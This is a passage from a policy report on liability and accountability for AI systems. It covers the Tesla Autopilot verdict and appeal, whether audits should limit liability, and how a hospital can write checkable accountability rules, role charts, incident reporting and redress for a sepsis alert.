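The car had recorded a "snapshot" of what its cameras and software detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, but Tesla said it did not have the snapshot.

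In 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that this could overwrite the evidence. He worked from a copy instead and found the snapshot within minutes. The records also showed that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she refused both requests but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data. She found Tesla negligent but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately hidden or destroyed the data, and noted that the plaintiffs had everything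 they needed three months before the trial. Electrek attributes a later finding of "willful" violations to this case, but another Electrek report shows that a court made such a finding in a different lawsuit over a death.

Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, that is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer said the snapshot proved that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

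#### The verdict

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) gives the totals. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* give the split between the plaintiffs.

| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
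| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation for the whole loss | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of it | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee's share came to about $86 million, but he was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay it. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

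Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the Tesla's driver. With the same division of fault, a driver who sued would have received nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who are mostly to blame. The verdict is therefore better evidence of Tesla's liability to bystanders than to its customers.

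#### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, Carrier Management (2026) reports. Tesla appealed. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems had died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla.

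The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other trade groups, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the Model S should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. According to the brief, these features were not standard, and the last could cause needless braking. The brief also says the driver, McGee, overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator.

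Under the EU's new directive, Tesla would have owed the victims of a similar crash full compensation despite McGee's fault, though it could then have tried to recover part of it from him. The directive provides no punitive damages. On the Florida figures, Tesla would have paid $129 million instead of $243 million, although European courts usually award far less for the same injuries. The court could also have presumed a defect if Tesla had failed to disclose the snapshot, even unintentionally.

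### Who should bear the cost

Supporters of strict liability argue that whoever controls a risk should pay for the harm it causes. A supplier that has to pay for every death caused by a defect will look for cheap ways to prevent such deaths, including precautions that no court would think to require. It can also insure itself and spread the cost across its customers, which a bereaved family can't do.

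Supporters of fault-based rules reply that a company shouldn't pay if it took every reasonable precaution. The Chamber of Commerce warns that heavy liability acts as an "innovation tax" and could keep lifesaving features off the market. That could happen if the hospital gave up its alarm and went back to having none. But the Miami jury also faulted Tesla for leaving out features, so the verdict gives carmakers a reason to add safeguards.

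Control of an AI system is often divided, as it was between the sepsis software's supplier and the hospital. It seems best to let the victim collect damages from the company that sold the defective system, and to divide the cost among the companies according to fault afterwards, since they have the logs and contracts needed to argue about fault. Fault liability would still be necessary for a hospital that misused software that wasn't defective.

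### Whether passing an audit should reduce liability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets certain conditions. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that companies would then have a reason to pay for audits and would know in advance what the law requires of them.

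A safe harbour that fully protects audited suppliers from liability could discourage repairs. Suppose a supplier learns of a fault that its auditor missed. A repair would cost €1 million and prevent deaths for which the supplier would otherwise expect to pay €3 million. Making the repair would save the supplier €2 million if it were fully liable, but would lose it €1 million if it were fully protected. If the audit only halved its liability, the supplier would still save €500,000 by repairing this fault, but it would leave an equally harmful one that cost €2 million to fix.

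Under American medical-device law, a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits can depend on how thoroughly the government reviewed its device. In 2008, the US Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because the device had passed the federal government's strictest review, which took officials about 1,200 hours on average. In 1996, it had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that had gone through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours. Few AI audits resemble the stricter review, and in most AI audits the company chooses and pays the auditor. If such audits provided a safe harbour from liability, Gujarat's plants could have gained that protection with the reports they bought.

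Meeting an industry standard is also weak grounds for protection from liability, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none. The Chamber of Commerce argues for a narrower protection, saying that Florida law rules out punitive damages for products that meet all industry standards.

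EU law treats an AI system's regulatory compliance separately from its manufacturer's liability for defects. European Parliament Research explains that the AI Act presumes a system complies if it meets the official harmonised standards. The product liability directive does not presume that such a system is free of defects. Compliance exempts a manufacturer from liability only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect.

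An audit should therefore count as evidence of care, not as immunity from liability. A good audit could reduce fines and punitive damages, which depend on how badly a company behaved, but not compensation for an injured person, whose losses are the same with or without an audit. Even that reduction should apply only if the auditor was independent, tested the version that caused the harm and examined the part that failed.

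An audit can also increase liability. If the hospital's auditor had warned that a threshold of 0.40 was dangerous and the hospital had ignored the warning, the audit report would be the family's best evidence. This may lead some companies to avoid audits, much as some of New York's employers seem to have kept unfavourable results to themselves. Lawmakers could counter this by making audits compulsory for critical systems.

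## How to specify an accountability governance process

Liability law mostly determines who pays after a patient has died. A hospital can specify in writing beforehand who is accountable for its sepsis alert, to whom, and what happens if the alert fails. It can enforce only duties specific enough for someone to breach. A useful test of a clause is whether two independent reviewers with the same records would agree on whether the hospital had complied with it.

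### The elements, in order

| Element | Weak wording | Checkable wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | "We use the alert safely" | "The alert pages a nurse for at least nine in ten adult ward patients who develop sepsis" |
| Accountable person | "The digital team oversees the alert" | "The medical director, whose name and deputy are in the register, answers for this outcome" |
| Authority | "Staff may raise concerns" | "The medical director can switch off the alert at any hour without anyone's approval" |
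| Threshold for action | "We monitor performance closely" | "If the alert misses 12 or more of the 75 most recent sepsis patients, the medical director restores the previous version or suspends the alert within 24 hours" |
| Records | "We keep appropriate logs" | "The hospital stores the input, version, threshold, score and page for every decision for three years, and for ten after a death or complaint" |
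| Audits | "We welcome regular audits" | "An outside auditor tests the alert every March, and within 30 days of a new model version or a death" |
| Forum | "Leadership receives updates" | "The board's safety committee questions the medical director every quarter, and can demand any record and order a suspension" |
| Incident notice | "Staff should report problems" | "Staff report a missed case within 24 hours, and the hospital tells the supplier within 48" |
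| Consequences | "We take breaches seriously" | "If the supplier misses a repair deadline, it loses 10% of its annual fee" |
| Redress | "Patients can complain" | "Within ten working days, the hospital tells the patient or family in writing what happened and how to claim" |
| Review | "We update this policy as needed" | "This process lapses on 31 March unless the committee renews it after reading the year's incidents" |

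The order matters because later elements depend on earlier ones. The hospital has to define an outcome before it can set a threshold for it, and someone has to be named before the committee can question them.

The list of outcomes should include harms that can increase when others are reduced. If it includes only missed cases, the medical director can meet the standard by lowering the alarm threshold until nurses receive so many pages that they ignore them. The hospital would therefore also need a limit on false pages, and probably a limit on the difference in missed cases between ethnic groups.

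A threshold for action has to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital treats 75 sepsis patients a quarter and suspends the alert if it misses 12 or more of them. An alert that catches nine in ten patients on average will still miss that many in about 7% of quarters. If the alert has slipped to eight in ten, the rule will detect this in any given quarter about 84% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real declines but also suspend a sound alert more often.

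### One name for each outcome

Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has made individual executives at British banks accountable for specific areas. After the 2008 financial crisis, executives had often escaped penalties by pointing to collective decisions. Under the regime, regulators approve the people in a bank's top posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

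The regime also applies to managers who rely on suppliers. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB got enough evidence that its supplier was ready. His fine came five years after the failure, a long delay if the purpose is to change managers' behaviour. The regime has no dedicated post for AI, so a bank must decide whether a lending model is the responsibility of the head of lending or the head of risk.

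The EU's AI Act is less strict about naming who is responsible. Article 17 will require providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. These responsibilities must cover everything else in the quality management system, including testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reports. The article does not require providers to make one person responsible for each outcome, give anyone the power to stop a system, or set consequences for managers who neglect their duties. It also applies only to providers, so a hospital that buys its alert has to write its own framework.

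Sharing accountability among several managers can weaken it. A manager who is solely responsible for reading monthly reports might miss one in ten. If three managers share the duty and each reads only half of the reports because the others are reading them too, all three will miss about one in eight (0.5^3), assuming they choose which to read independently. It can still be sensible for three people to read the reports, as long as one of them is accountable for any that all three miss.

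### Signatures without authority

Naming someone as responsible for an AI system is unfair, and not very useful, if that person can only sign off on it. A doctor who has to approve an AI alert the day before launch, after the hospital has paid for it and trained the staff, is unlikely to refuse.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, recommends "effective challenge" of models. This means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance also recommends specifying which individuals are responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring, and applies the same principles to models bought from vendors.

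An auditor can check the last of these conditions by counting how often reviewers reject systems or request changes. If a hospital's reviewer has approved all 60 systems without requesting a change, the auditor should ask what happened the last time the reviewer objected, even though the systems may all have been excellent.

The bank guidance leaves large gaps. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although a bank's general risk management should still cover them. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI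 and AI agents.

Whoever has the authority to stop a system also needs alternatives to stopping it, because switching off an alert can hurt patients too. If an alert used to catch 90% of cases and now catches 80%, but nurses scoring patients by hand would catch only 70%, suspending it would mean more missed cases. The medical director should therefore also be able to restore an earlier version, change the threshold or limit the alert to certain wards.

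### Management systems without a pass mark

Two well-known frameworks help organisations arrange these duties but do not set a performance standard for their systems. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign roles and authority, carry out internal audits and review the results. It also covers how an organisation divides responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. But each organisation sets its own objectives, so two hospitals could both be certified even if one requires its alert to catch 90% of cases and the other only 60%.

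The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. The framework lists questions to ask and evidence to collect for each of four areas: governance, data, performance and monitoring. That makes it a practical starting point for an auditor, but it leaves thresholds to each agency and sets no penalties.

In August 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues proposed the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF) for applications built on language models, based on a review of 122 studies. The framework divides accountability into four layers: where the data and model come from, how the application works, human oversight, and governance with redress. They found that researchers often call for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. They also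 found no shared measures of accountability and little testing of whether the proposed mechanisms work.

The most useful idea in LAAF is that someone should answer for the choice of threshold. Suppose the hospital's chatbot drafts a discharge letter that makes four factual claims, and a checking program finds support for three of them in the patient's file, so the letter scores 0.75. If the hospital sends letters scoring below 0.85 to a doctor, the doctor will see this one, but at a threshold of 0.70 it would go straight to the patient. Chaturvedi and colleagues would have the hospital record why it chose its threshold.

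The review describes LAAF as a synthesis of the literature rather than a validated tool, so a hospital that adopts it would be among the first to test whether it works. The review also treats the AI Act's high-risk rules as in force since August 2026, but they were postponed, so its legal mapping needs correcting.

### Finding out who really did what

A chart of duties shows who was supposed to act. To find out who did, an auditor has to ask. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a way for outsiders to do this:

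1. They draw a matrix of six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the people the system affects) against the stages of the system's life. They leave the cells blank, because involvement differs from one system to another.
2. They find a named person for each role and interview them. One question for leaders is what would make them shut the system down.
3. They collect the data, code, models and documents.
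4. They grade each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Process and outcome get separate grades, so careful preparation can't make up for a poor result.
5. They give the whole system one of four overall grades. One of these is for cases in which the assessors did not have enough access to judge.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

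A leader at the firm said the project came about because the company was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the tool was feasible, and the developers had not properly consulted the staff it was meant to help. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the model, and one end user wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it.

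A test of the model would miss problems like these. They suggest that a register of accountable people needs a handover procedure, because the person who made a decision may have left before anyone asks about it. They also suggest that an outsider should start asking questions before the organisation builds anything, while it is still easy to stop.

The trial could not show that the method improves AI systems. Kim and colleagues collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested the process half of the method much more thoroughly than the outcomes half. They interviewed nobody from the affected public, and one participant doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would follow organisations for years and compare those that used the method with those that didn't.

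### Utah's staged pilot

A process can also specify how much evidence a system needs before it gets more freedom. Utah is trying this with software from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatment to adults without an office visit. The AI can only choose among preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

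- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample every week.

By the 3/n rule, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3%, and finding none in 500 would put it at 0.6%. That is reasonable evidence about common mistakes but not about rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction that the AI should have foreseen, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 patients will have it.

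Weekly samples would be slow to reveal a new fault. If one in 100 prescriptions is wrong, a physician who reads 20 a week has an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in any given week, and would need five or six weeks on average to find the first. That delay may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a sepsis alert.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. But a physician who sees the same photograph and patient's answers as the AI may overlook the same problem. Following up with patients to see whether their skin improved would provide better evidence than agreement between clinicians and the system.

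At 96% agreement, a physician would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions, so someone has to decide in advance how many objections are too many. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to ask companies for the benchmarks they must meet to reach the next phase and a plan to go back a phase if performance worsens. Another of the state's pilots requires over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. Four disagreements in the first 250 would pass and five would fail, so anyone with the records can check the result. However, a system that passed with four could still have a long-run disagreement rate of nearly 4%.

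The signed *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it must submit those terms to the state before launch. Users who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement waives a law. These clauses provide strong redress, but they assign the duties to two related companies rather than to a named person.

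It is less clear who can stop such a pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state's AI office declined. The board had expertise but could only advise on the pilot.

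The federal government may be a second forum, above the state. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's earlier prescription programme.

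### A missed case, traced through a role chart

The hospital could draw up a RACI chart for its sepsis alert. For each stage, the chart would list who is responsible for the work (R), the one person accountable for it (A), and who is consulted (C) and informed (I).

| Stage | Supplier's product head | Medical director | Head of IT | Chief nurse | Data analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
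| Building and testing the model | A, R | I | – | – | – |
| Local test and choice of threshold | C | A | C | C | R |
| Laboratory feeds and pagers | C | I | A, R | I | – |
| Response to pages | – | C | – | A, R | – |
| Monthly monitoring | I | A | – | – | R |
| Software updates | A | I | R | – | – |

The chart looks complete, since every row has exactly one A. A missed case shows that it isn't.

Suppose the supplier sends an update that makes the software read lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, the unit the hospital's laboratory still uses. Lactate levels in the blood often rise in sepsis. The software now treats a dangerous result of 4 millimoles per litre as about 0.4, which is healthy. Nine days later, a patient with sepsis gets a low score, no page goes out, and the patient dies.

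The supplier had tested the update only on data in the new unit. The head of IT installed it and checked that it ran. Another hospital had told the supplier about the error on the fourth day, and the supplier was still working on a repair. The number of pages fell by almost half after the update, but the chief nurse received only the share of pages her staff answered, which stayed high. The day after the death, the data analyst noticed the fall and told the medical director, who ordered the alert turned off. But the software ran on the supplier's servers, and the contract gave the supplier two working days to act.

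| What the hospital finds | Kind of gap | Change to the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody had to repeat the local test after an update | Duty without an owner | The medical director answers for a test on stored cases before any update goes live |
| The chief nurse could not see that pages had fallen | Owner without information | She receives a daily count, and a fall of a third triggers a check |
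| The medical director could not switch off the alert | Owner without power | The hospital gets its own switch, and nurses score patients by hand while the alert is off |
| The supplier knew of the fault but did not warn the hospital | Supplier outside the process | The contract requires a warning to all customers within 24 hours |
| Nobody had the duty to tell the family | Duty without an owner | The chief executive answers for telling them |

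The first change would probably have prevented the death, and it would take little work. The analyst could rerun 50 stored cases through the old and new versions and compare the scores. This comparison needs far fewer cases than estimating a failure rate, because the fault changes the score of almost every patient with a high lactate result.

The fourth change is the hardest to obtain. A hospital's internal policy does not bind its supplier, so the contract has to state all of the supplier's duties. A small hospital has little power to negotiate with a large software company, but hospitals could agree on a common set of clauses and refuse to buy without them.

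### Reporting errors without automatic blame

A near miss can reveal gaps like these before anyone dies, but only if someone reports it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood a clearance, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

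The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports.

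Automatic blame discourages people from admitting mistakes. If a nurse expects to lose her job for leaving the ward's phone in a drawer, she has a reason to put it back and claim that no page arrived. The hospital then investigates its pagers and doesn't find out that the phone was in a drawer. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found higher recorded rates of drug errors in teams with better leadership and relationships, apparently because their members felt able to admit mistakes. A hospital that rewards wards for reporting few errors may therefore be rewarding those that don't report them.

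Accountability requires possible consequences, and a promise never to punish anyone would remove them. Many safety experts favour a "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate harm. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If most nurses on the ward leave the phone in the drawer because it disturbs patients at night, punishing one of them won't solve the problem.

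People still disagree about which mistakes deserve punishment, and a court may judge a case differently from a hospital. In 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at a hospital in Leicester, England. His doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, made serious mistakes, but she was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. Many British doctors then worried that prosecutors could use doctors' written reflections on their mistakes against them.

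The hospital can reduce this tension by not using a nurse's prompt and honest report to discipline her, while keeping the phone records and the alert's log available to investigators, the family and the courts. US law makes a similar distinction, protecting certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations but not the original medical records. The hospital can then reserve penalties for people who hide an error, alter a record or ignore a known fault. Most of these penalties would fall on managers and suppliers, who can do more than the nurse to prevent the next death.

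Internal deadlines also have to fit the legal ones. EU medical-device law requires a manufacturer to report a death that its device may have caused within ten days of learning of it. If a hospital takes three weeks to tell the manufacturer, other hospitals keep using the faulty software in the meantime.

### Redress that does not wait for a complaint

Patients usually don't know when an alarm should have sounded but didn't, so the hospital has to start the redress process. In the lactate case, the log lists every patient the software scored between the update and the repair. The hospital can recalculate their scores in the correct unit, identify the patients for whom the software should have sent a page, and write to them or their families. Without this step, only the family of the patient who died would learn about the fault, and other patients might attribute lasting injuries to bad luck.

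The letter should explain what happened, correct any error in the patient's file and state how to claim compensation. Someone independent of the hospital should decide disputed claims by a fixed date. Redress should not depend on the family agreeing to keep quiet, because a secret settlement would hide the fault from other hospitals.

People can also be compensated without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of carelessness, and it generally bars them from suing for the same losses. Staff then have less to fear from reporting mistakes honestly. But a hospital or supplier that does not pay for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, unless whoever compensates the patient can recover the money from it.
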